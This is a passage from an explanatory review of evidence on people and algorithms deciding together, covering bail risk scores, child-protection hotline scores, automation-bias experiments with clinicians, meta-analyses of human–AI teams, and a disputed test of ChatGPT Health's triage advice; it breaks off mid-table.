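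The weaker judges also overreacted to individual cases. After they heard the case of a defendant accused of a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the following four shifts, even though such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant. The stronger judges' rate hardly changed.

The stronger group beat the score by 1.5 percentage points overall, but some of its judges probably did worse than the score, because the group included every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse was below 90%. Its judges were also more likely to order supervision (by 12.8 points) and conditions concerning drugs or alcohol (by 9.3 points). If those measures kept people out of trouble, some of the group's advantage came from their effect after release, and the judges were not necessarily better at predicting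 risk.

### Judges with other aims

A judge may override a risk score because she has another goal. She might accept the score's estimate that a single mother has a 30% chance of missing court and still release her for the sake of her children. Counting that as a failed prediction would be a mistake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem, and it is worst in sentencing, where judges can lawfully consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk.

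Bail is a better test because the law in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges may break that rule or care about some kinds of misconduct more than others, so the researchers repeated the analysis using different outcome measures. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the score. When they grouped defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. Judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to have smaller racial disparities in their decisions, so a concern for racial fairness doesn't explain the other judges' poor results.

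These checks make other aims an unlikely explanation for most of the gap. They can't rule out an aim that applies across all the recorded groups, such as sympathy for defendants with sick parents. But even if judges were pursuing such aims, the city would still have had more misconduct than was necessary to serve the law's stated purpose.

Judges may also want to protect themselves from blame. Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that judges expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the system recommended it. A judge might estimate the danger at 10% with or without the recommendation, but the risk she will accept might rise from 8% to 12% when she has it. In that case, her earlier disagreement with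 the score reflected how much risk she would accept, not how dangerous she thought the defendant was.

### When the score itself was wrong

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child-abuse hotline workers a risk score in August 2016. The score runs from 1 to 20 and draws on hundreds of facts from official records to predict whether a child will be placed outside the home or reported again. If the predicted risk of placement was 18 or more, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. The county later discovered that a technical fault had given the system wrong values, including zeros in place of a history of official contact. Most of the resulting scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

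De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated nearly 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. If they had followed the displayed score blindly, the two rates would have been about the same. When the correct score called for an investigation, workers investigated at about the same rate no matter how far the displayed score fell below it, even when the gap was more than 12 points.

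Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports the system had marked for mandatory investigation, and still investigated 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They were clearly less likely to investigate when the score was too high only at the top of the scale.

The workers could avoid the fault's effects without noticing it, because they had heard the call and could look up the same records that the system was misreading. Even a worker who ignored the score and read the file would have made decisions that matched the corrected score better than the displayed one. The workers did give the score some weight, though. After the system was introduced, they investigated 71% of the reports whose correct score warranted an investigation, up from 58%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

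The study's main standard for judging decisions is the output of the same system after it was repaired. It therefore shows that people can limit the damage from a broken score, but not that they are right when they override a working one. Investigators' visits to families provide some outside evidence. Among the reports with displayed scores between 11 and 15 that workers chose to investigate, investigators opened a case for more than half of those with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others. But nobody visited the families whose reports the workers had dismissed, so the figures would not include dangers that both the workers and the faulty score missed.

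In laboratory studies, researchers can give people wrong advice at random, which would be unethical with real reports of child abuse. The hotline study shows what happened under real conditions, but those conditions were favourable because, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, the workers had learned to do the job without a score. New staff who have always had a score may be less practised at reading the records for themselves.

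### A trial in child protection

A randomised trial avoids many of these difficulties because chance decides which cases get a score. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes one that covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random half of the families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child, based on the predicted chance that the child would enter foster care within two years. That chance was below 0.5% for a score of 1 and 48% for a score of 20. The teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of cases where they could see it.

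The researchers judged the results by hospital records, which the score's designers had not used and the child-protection agency did not control. They combined six measures, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs, into an index of harm.

| | Without the score | Effect of the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index (standard deviations) | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (−21%) | 0.068 |
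| Urgent admissions per child | 0.543 | −0.069 (−13%) | 0.11 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points (−60%) | 0.004 |

All six measures fell, though no single fall was statistically significant at the 5% level. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance but not the way of combining them into an index, though other ways of combining them gave similar results. They had not planned the analysis of the worst 1%. They detected no change in repeat reports or in the number of children removed from their homes. The evidence that the score helped is therefore good but not overwhelming.

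With the score, workers investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy. They didn't do this by obeying the score, since they investigated about 30% of reports with or without it, and having it made them no more likely to investigate children with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that, with the score, teams didn't have to piece together a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed.

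When the team disagrees with this score, it often isn't disputing how much danger the child is in, which is what the score estimates, but deciding how much good a visit would do. The score also doesn't take account of the new allegation. A child with no official history can have a low score, but Colorado law requires an investigation if the caller makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse. Another child may have a score of 20 because of a long history, while the new report describes nothing that legally counts as abuse. If investigators visited a high-scoring family a month ago, another visit might achieve little.

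The trial had no group in which the score alone determined decisions, because that would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills estimated that workers with the score would probably have done better than the score alone. But that estimate depends on inferring what would have happened to children under decisions nobody made, so it is weaker than their finding that workers did better with the score than without it.

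### A trial in a Wisconsin court

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, with a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. Court staff gave the judge a printout with the score and a recommendation only if the last digit of the case number was even. The score uses nine facts about the defendant, including age and past convictions. The judge could release the defendant on a signed promise to return, called a signature bond, or demand cash bail.

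The trial assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The interim data cover 1,891 defendants from the first 12 months, each followed for a year. The agreement figures in the table come from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which uses a slightly updated version of the data.

| | Without the score (943) | With the score (948) |
|---|---|---|
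| Signature bond | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Missed a court date | 276 (29.3%) | 282 (29.7%) |
| New criminal activity | 264 (28.0%) | 259 (27.3%) |
| New violent criminal activity | 49 (5.2%) | 60 (6.3%) |

The judge agreed with the score more often after seeing it, so it changed some decisions. But the number of people released without cash bail stayed the same, and defendants behaved about as well in both groups. Before these results came in, the county decided that staff would print the score for every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020, according to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

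### Counting errors that nobody sees

Equal rates of misconduct don't prove that the score didn't affect the quality of the judge's decisions, because the score could have changed how often the judge demanded cash bail needlessly. Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to compare the errors in the two groups even though one kind of error can't be observed.

They count a decision as wrong if the judge grants a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves, or demands cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. For missed court dates, the records show the first kind of error for 218 of 943 defendants (23.1%) without the score and 221 of 948 (23.3%) with it. The second kind of error isn't recorded. But because case numbers determined which defendants had a score, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would turn up after a signature bond. The judge either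 gave these people a signature bond, and they were recorded as turning up, or wrongly demanded cash. So if the share who got a signature bond and turned up is lower in one group, the share wrongly asked for cash should be higher in that group by about the same amount.

Without the score, 487 of 943 defendants got a signature bond and turned up, compared with 484 of 948 with it, a drop of 0.6 percentage points. Needless demands for cash must therefore have risen by about 0.6 points. The first kind of error rose by 0.2 points, so errors rose by 0.8 points overall. With this many cases, chance alone could easily produce a difference of seven points in either direction. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but a modest benefit or harm is still possible.

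The method requires that the score affect defendants only through the judge's decision. The comparison would be inaccurate if the judge told a man that a computer had rated him dangerous and this made him more careful, or if the judge learned from the scores and applied the lessons to cases without one. The researchers tried to limit the second problem by using only each person's first case. The definition of a correct decision is also narrow. If a man would miss court with or without cash bail, requiring it counts as correct even though it achieves nothing.

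The score is harder to evaluate on its own because judges made the decision in every case. When the score and the judge agree, both are right or both are wrong, so only disagreements affect the comparison. Among defendants whose judge didn't see the score, the two disagreed in 284 cases. In 195 of these, the score recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, so the outcome under a signature bond is known. In the other 89, the judge required cash bail and the score didn't recommend it, so the outcome under a signature bond is unknown.

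Suppose 60 of the 195 missed court. The judge was then wrong about 60 people and the score about 135, so the score made 75 more errors in this group. If all of the other 89 would have turned up without paying cash, the judge was wrong about all 89, and the score made 14 fewer errors than the judge overall. If none would have, the score made 164 more, so the true difference lies between these two figures. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such ranges using the other half of the trial, in which the judge saw the score. That judge gave signature bonds to more of the people the score recommended them for, so fewer of those people's outcomes are missing, and the people in the two halves should otherwise be alike.

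For missed court dates and for violent crime, the score made more errors than the judge throughout the range, whether or not the judge saw the score. Most of the extra errors were cases of needless cash bail. A large language model the researchers tested in 2024 also did worse than the judge.

This result depends heavily on treating the two kinds of error as equally bad. Under the threshold rule, F / (F + M), that means demanding cash only from people with a risk above 50%. Fewer than 6% of the defendants had a new violent offence on record, so hardly anyone would reach that threshold, and whichever side demanded cash more often was almost certain to do worse in the comparison. The score recommended cash in 36% of the cases where the judge didn't see it, and the judge demanded it in 25%. The method also works with other weights for the two errors, and Imai and colleagues found that the score's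 recommendations might be too severe unless a new crime is weighted heavily enough.

### Why the results conflict

Angelova and colleagues found that a score beat most judges, while Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a Wisconsin judge beat a score. Much of the conflict probably comes from how they compared the two. The first study compared each judge with the score at the same release rate, so that neither could do better just by being more lenient. The second used the score's recommendations unadjusted, and these were harsher than the judge's decisions. A score can rank defendants well by risk and still produce bad recommendations because someone has set the cut-off too low. To find out whether the Wisconsin judge was better at recognising dangerous people, researchers would need to adjust the cut-off until the score recommended cash bail in 25% of cases, the same rate at which the judge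 required it.

The judges also differed. According to Grimon and Mills, the Wisconsin trial evaluated only one judge, who could easily have belonged to a skilled minority like the 10% in the other city. That judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from lawyers about the defendant's job and family. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city generally decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so they had less private information that could justify an override.

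The two kinds of evidence agree more closely on what happens when a decision-maker receives a score. Decisions shift somewhat, but people still often override the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They cite a review of 22 observational studies that found small falls in jailing and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

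Child protection decisions can improve without workers agreeing more closely with the score. In Allegheny, workers moved towards the score after it was introduced, and investigators opened new cases for 21% of the families they investigated, up from 18%. Colorado's workers did not move towards theirs, yet fewer children in the trial ended up in hospital with injuries. Trying to reduce overrides in Colorado might have lost some of that benefit, because the workers knew what the caller had just reported and the score did not include it.

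## How people respond when the machine contradicts them

Court and child-protection records show how often people depart from a score, but nobody planned when those scores would be wrong. In an experiment, researchers can deliberately show people a false answer and count how many accept it.

### Nurses and misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant studied ten patients' vital signs and laboratory results and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10, according to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). A good rater gives high numbers to patients heading for an emergency and low numbers to the rest. Participants worked under four conditions: with no AI help, with an AI estimate of the chance of an emergency,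 with AI notes highlighting relevant data, or with both.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

A loss of more than 100% is possible because the measure is how well the ratings separate emergencies from other patients. If nurses without AI rate emergencies three points higher than other patients on average, a 100% loss closes that gap, so the ratings no longer distinguish the two groups. A 120% loss reverses it, and the nurses worry slightly more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

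Participants could see the vital signs, and without AI they easily judged some cases that the algorithm got wrong. The AI's notes made little difference, even when they didn't support its prediction. Rayo said the prediction, displayed as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Further analysis suggested that participants couldn't reliably tell when the AI was wrong.

Suppose every prediction were either of the best kind or of the most misleading kind. Using the midpoints of the two ranges, a 60% gain and a 108% loss, the harm would outweigh the benefit if more than about 36% of predictions were of the most misleading kind. Few hospitals would keep a system that misled them so often. But a tool can help on average and still do serious harm if its rare failures involve patients in danger.

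For this reason, Morey, Rayo and Woods recommend joint activity testing, a method they have used since 2020. Testers watch people use the tool on a range of difficult cases, including some it handles well, some moderately well and some very badly. They report the results for each level of performance separately, because an average can hide the worst failures. Every test will miss some failures, so the researchers advise helping staff notice and recover from the machine's mistakes rather than relying on fixing each failure a test finds.

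The method is slow and expensive, and it can't show how often people will be misled in practice, because the testers choose the cases. Nearly all the participants in the nurse study were students, and none could check on the patient in person. The study is good evidence that a bad prediction can cancel out what people know, but weaker evidence about how often this happens on a ward.

### A machine that gets worse

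A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested whether doctors notice when an AI system deteriorates. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) reports that 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Just one physician in eight mentioned the decline unprompted, and a direct question raised that share to 37.5%.

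The physicians both rejected good advice and accepted bad advice. At 90% reliability, the AI was wrong in about ten cases out of 100 and the physicians in about 19, so in at least nine cases they were wrong when the AI was right. At 0% reliability, they could be right only by disagreeing with the AI, and they were right 58% of the time, even though few of them reported that anything had changed.

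Neely doesn't report how the physicians would have scored without the AI, so we can't tell how much harm the failing AI did. If they would have scored 80%, the bad advice lowered their score by 22 percentage points. If they would have scored 60%, it had almost no effect, and most of the fall came from losing good advice. The researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in the final block, which may have made the cases harder.

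One group had to form its own view before seeing the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing. In the final block this group scored 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. With so few physicians, the gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the technique helped.

Neely doesn't explain why having doctors commit to an answer failed. A likely reason is that it gives them no new evidence. If a doctor isn't sure whether she heard a murmur, writing down "murmur" won't make her any surer, and the machine can still change her mind.

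*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people readily abandon a first answer when a machine contradicts them. In the first of two experiments, 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. They saw eight images flash past, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say which of the two it had shown. After they answered, a humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random.

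When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. These figures imply that they changed about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so their own memory still had some influence. Those who kept their answers had initially been 66% confident on average, compared with 49% for those who changed them.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and random advice deserves no trust. But the participants didn't know the advice was random and never learned which answers were correct. On Elga's equal weight view, someone who considers the robot an equally good judge should be 50% confident in each answer after a disagreement, and could reasonably choose either. Participants who thought the robot was more intelligent also deferred to it more often, so the main mistake may have been overestimating the robot.

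### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested BI-RADS grades, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that very experienced radiologists graded 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

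A wrong grade doesn't always affect the patient, since neither grade 1 nor grade 2 leads to a recall. Failing to flag a cancer is more serious. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study in which the AI wrongly cleared mammograms with cancer. The readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

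Some of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to be careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers doing unfamiliar tasks, whereas all four that didn't detect it used experts doing tasks that suited their work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

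Expertise and training aren't enough to prevent the problem. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) about fictitious patients. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those given answers with deliberate errors still scored significantly lower than those given correct ones. Having other evidence to check may help more, as it seems to have helped the Allegheny hotline workers when their score was faulty.

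When the judgment is a number, researchers can measure how far advice moves people:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are cancerous, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the pathologist has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts make such estimates alone, then again with AI two weeks later. The experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own, and more when they were short of time. Their estimates improved overall, but wrong advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of about 7%.

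Moving halfway towards an adviser's estimate, a weight of 0.5, is about right if the adviser is as accurate as the person and makes independent errors. The more accurate the adviser is compared with the person, the higher the weight should be. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, which is too little if the adviser is equally good.

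People can also give a machine too little weight because they have seen it fail. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for this. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform a human. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency, which they called "algorithm appreciation". People in their experiments gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

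These findings are compatible. People may start out trusting an algorithm and turn against it when they see its mistakes. But a doctor often doesn't see the mistakes, as in the heart-sound trial, or sees only the false alarms. After dismissing 50 flags on harmless scars, she may also dismiss one on a tumour. That might help explain why the London arbitrators overruled some of the AI's correct flags.

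Bad advice misleads people even when it doesn't come from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice significantly reduced participants' accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. Replacing the software with a second doctor would therefore not remove the problem if the first doctor could see the second's opinion.

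### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
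| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone were better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |

People usually performed better with AI than without it, but when the AI alone was better than people alone, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, and together they reached 69%. When classifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and together they reached 90%.

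In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision, so the combined result could differ from the AI's only where someone overruled it. Overruling the AI led to a net increase of about four errors per 100 cases with the hotel reviews and a net decrease of about 17 with the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

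Most of those experiments measured performance by a single score, such as accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a less accurate combination of people and AI may be preferable if the people prevent rare but very serious errors.

The same researchers have since repeated their review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. Results tended to be better when people and AI did different parts of the task, though the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

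*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports one exception, in which people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. Part of their skill seems to have been getting useful answers from the AI and checking them for errors. A radiologist who sees only a box the AI has drawn on an image has less opportunity to do that.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the 2024 results look so poor partly because participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical study gave them 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. In the few studies with feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), while in studies without feedback they did worse (g = −0.17). When the AI explained its answers,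 the figures were 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. No study had randomly varied the feedback, so this evidence is only suggestive.

If Berger and colleagues are right, people who judge danger are in a difficult position, because their feedback is often late or missing. A radiologist who dismisses a flag may wait three years to learn that it marked a cancer, and a judge gets no feedback on the people she jails.

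### What cardiologists say they would do

Experiments usually make people choose an answer, but a doctor can also look for more evidence. Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, asked 61 British consultant cardiologists what they would do if an AI tool contradicted their diagnosis of coronary artery disease. The cardiologists most often said they would order more tests. Many others said they would ask a colleague or review the patient's records, and a few said they would do nothing.

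Ordering a test is often the right response. A disagreement can easily leave the risk between Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds, where it is high enough to justify a test but too low to justify treatment. The test also provides evidence that neither side had.

On average, the cardiologists said that if the AI contradicted their diagnosis of disease, they would need to be 69% confident to stand by it without further action. To stand by their view that a patient was healthy, they would need to be 65% confident. Taken literally, the second answer means doing nothing about a patient with a 35% chance of coronary disease, so they may not have meant these figures as probabilities. Cardiologists with more confidence in AI wanted to be surer before standing by a diagnosis of disease. These answers describe what the cardiologists expected to do, and the nurse study suggests that people can be swayed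 without realising it.

Mahdavi and colleagues also examined how often cardiologists disagreed with EchoGo Pro, a system that reads ultrasound scans of the heart under stress. Of 854 scans, the software rejected 222 as too poor to read, and the cardiologists found another seven inconclusive. On the remaining 625, the two agreed 82% of the time. But both classed most of these patients as healthy, so they would often have agreed by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, works out at about 0.30. The software rated 77 patients as low risk whom the cardiologists considered diseased, and 36 as high risk whom the cardiologists had cleared.

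If cardiologists ordered another test for every patient they cleared but the software flagged, about 4% of patients would get one. That would mean about 2,600 extra tests a year across the roughly 61,000 such scans done in Britain. Whether the tests would be worthwhile depends on how many of these patients have the disease, and comparing the software with the cardiologists can't show that.

### Why a verdict given afterwards is weaker evidence

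Once someone has seen the machine's answer, her verdict is no longer an independent second opinion. In the worked example with 20,000 cases, 200 of them dangerous, suppose the person sees the machine's verdict before giving hers and, whenever she would have disagreed, adopts the machine's verdict half the time at random.

| | Independent verdicts | She gives way in half of disputes |
|---|---|---|
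| Disputed cases | 2,824 | 1,412 |
| Chance of danger if both flag | 59% | 13% |
| Chance of danger if only the machine flags | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Chance of danger if only the person flags | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Chance of danger if neither flags | 0.02% | 0.07% |

The two now agree on 93% of cases instead of 86%, but their agreement is much weaker evidence. A flag from the machine alone implies an 8% risk. That rises to 59% if the person also flags the case independently, but only to 13% if she flags it after seeing the machine's verdict.

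Her own accuracy would not reveal the problem. Her sensitivity rises from 80% to 85% and her specificity falls from 95% to 92.5%, so her d′ hardly changes (2.49 before and 2.48 after). A hospital that checked only her results would conclude that she was as skilled as before and might keep treating her agreement with the machine as confirmation.

The drone experiment implies that people abandon wrong answers more readily than correct ones. If she did so at the same rates, the chance of danger after an alarm she maintained against the machine would be 2.9% instead of 1.8%. The chance after a joint alarm would still be only about 13%, because she would have adopted so many of the machine's false alarms.

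Kempt and Nagel hoped that making physicians commit to a diagnosis first would stop them working backward from the machine's answer. The heart-sound trial gives little reason to expect better final decisions from committing first, but the first answer is still valuable if the hospital records it, because it can be statistically combined with the machine's answer even if the doctor later changes her mind. Berger and colleagues note that combining independent human and AI judgments in this way has a well-documented record of outperforming either alone.

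## Medical cases and hazard videos made for testing

When a hospital records a doctor's first answer and the AI's, finding out which was right can take years. Researchers can avoid the wait by writing the cases themselves and setting the correct answers in advance. They can include as many emergencies as they like and give every system the same facts. They can also change one detail of a case and keep the rest the same, which nobody can do with a real patient.

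The correct answer to an invented case is only what the people who wrote it believe it to be. If two doctors disagree about an invented patient, no biopsy or later heart attack will show who is right. The researchers also choose the mix of cases, so the error rate in the test is a poor guide to the error rate in use. And a question about an invented patient has no answer unless somebody wrote one beforehand.

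### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within weeks, OpenAI reported that it had about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). From 9 to 11 January, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how urgently the chatbot told people to seek care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

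The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and medical history, and another that added measurements such as blood tests and pulse. For each of the 60 cases, ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency room now. Three physicians on the team set the correct answers from published guidelines. They accepted only one level of urgency for half the cases and either of two neighbouring levels for the other half.

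The researchers ran every case under 16 conditions, which gave 960 responses. They varied the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. In 33 of the 64 responses about clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent level than the physicians had. It also advised seeing a doctor for 65% of the patients who could safely have stayed at home.

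The 52% comes from just two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones.

| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 16 | 15 |
| Asthma attack, with measurements | 16 | 13 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 | 0 |
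| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 16 | 5 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 128 | 0 |

If the researchers had paired ketoacidosis with stroke instead of asthma, they would have reported a rate of about 8%. Across all six emergencies the rate is 17%, though the four textbook cases date from 27 January, when OpenAI may already have changed the model. None of these figures estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies among its users, because nobody chose the six illnesses to match what users ask about. The 16 conditions don't make up for having so few illnesses. As a reviewer of Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper pointed out, the variations rarely changed the answer, so the 960 responses were far from 960 independent tests.

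The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used an inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with measurements, the patient also had raised carbon dioxide in the blood, which Ramaswamy and colleagues consider a sign of approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health identified the wheezing and the poor response to the inhaler, but it usually recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours because the patient could still speak in full sentences. All five misses in the ketoacidosis case were in the version with blood tests. ChatGPT Health often named the condition correctly but treated other results, such as a normal potassium level, as reassuring.

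### What a companion's remark changed

In the borderline cases, where the physicians accepted two levels of urgency, ChatGPT Health departed from its baseline answer more often when a friend or relative played down the symptoms. It did so in 32 of 240 responses with the remark (13.3%) and 8 of 240 without it (3.3%). But only 21 of those 40 changes were towards less urgent care, and just three of the 480 borderline responses recommended less urgent care than the physicians considered safe.

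The remark had no detectable effect when the patient clearly needed care within 48 hours. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 13% of those responses with the remark and 18% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. DHInsights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026) describes the system as easily persuaded by friends and family, which is too strong a claim for these results.

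The researchers also tested whether ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis line to people who described suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in only four of 14 cases. In one of them, it appeared all 16 times when the person described only symptoms, and never when the researchers added normal laboratory results. Normal results don't make a suicidal person safer, so the system was responding to something irrelevant. The researchers could make such a clean comparison only because they wrote both versions of the case.

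Mount Sinai quotes the senior researcher, Girish Nadkarni, as saying that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", but the evidence for that is weaker. The banner appeared in 17% of responses about people with active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, 24% about people with active thoughts but no method, and 6% about people with passive thoughts. In each of the first two groups, every appearance came from just one of the three scenarios. The alerts were erratic, but with so few scenarios it is hard to say that they followed any pattern.

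### The dispute over the format

OpenAI objected to how the researchers asked their questions. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Gizmodo that, in practice, users and the chatbot often ask follow-up questions that can change the assessment of risk. In the test prompt, the researchers instructed ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to pick a single letter even if it would normally ask for more details.

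Reviewers had raised a similar objection before publication, and one suggested letting the system answer in its own words. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that with fixed choices, researchers don't have to interpret each answer. They conceded that the format could hide hedged advice and that they had not tried other wording. They also argued that their tidy descriptions were the easiest conditions the system would ever face, so it was unlikely to do better with real people who leave things out.

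That argument is plausible but incomplete. A patient who forgets to mention a symptom makes the task harder, but a chatbot that can ask questions may still get that information. Testing is the only way to find out which effect is larger.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran two replications to find out how much the format mattered. They couldn't access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

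The first replication used 17 new scenarios and five models. The models chose the right level of urgency 63.6% of the time with the exam-style prompt, and 70.1% of the time when they received messages written as a patient might write them and could answer freely. The difference was much larger for one asthma case, which the researchers ran 25 times per format without changing its content. When asked to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care four times, Gemini 3 Flash six times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. All three recommended it every time when they could answer in their own words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats.

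In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers concluded from this replication that natural interaction fixes the models' triage. They reject that claim in the current version because the second replication had the opposite result. That replication used the 60 original cases, each under only one of the 16 conditions, with six models and four formats. A physician checked that the patient-style versions conveyed the same facts and urgency, and the researchers replaced eight that didn't.

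| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct overall | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the full exam-style prompt | 81.8% | 16.7% |
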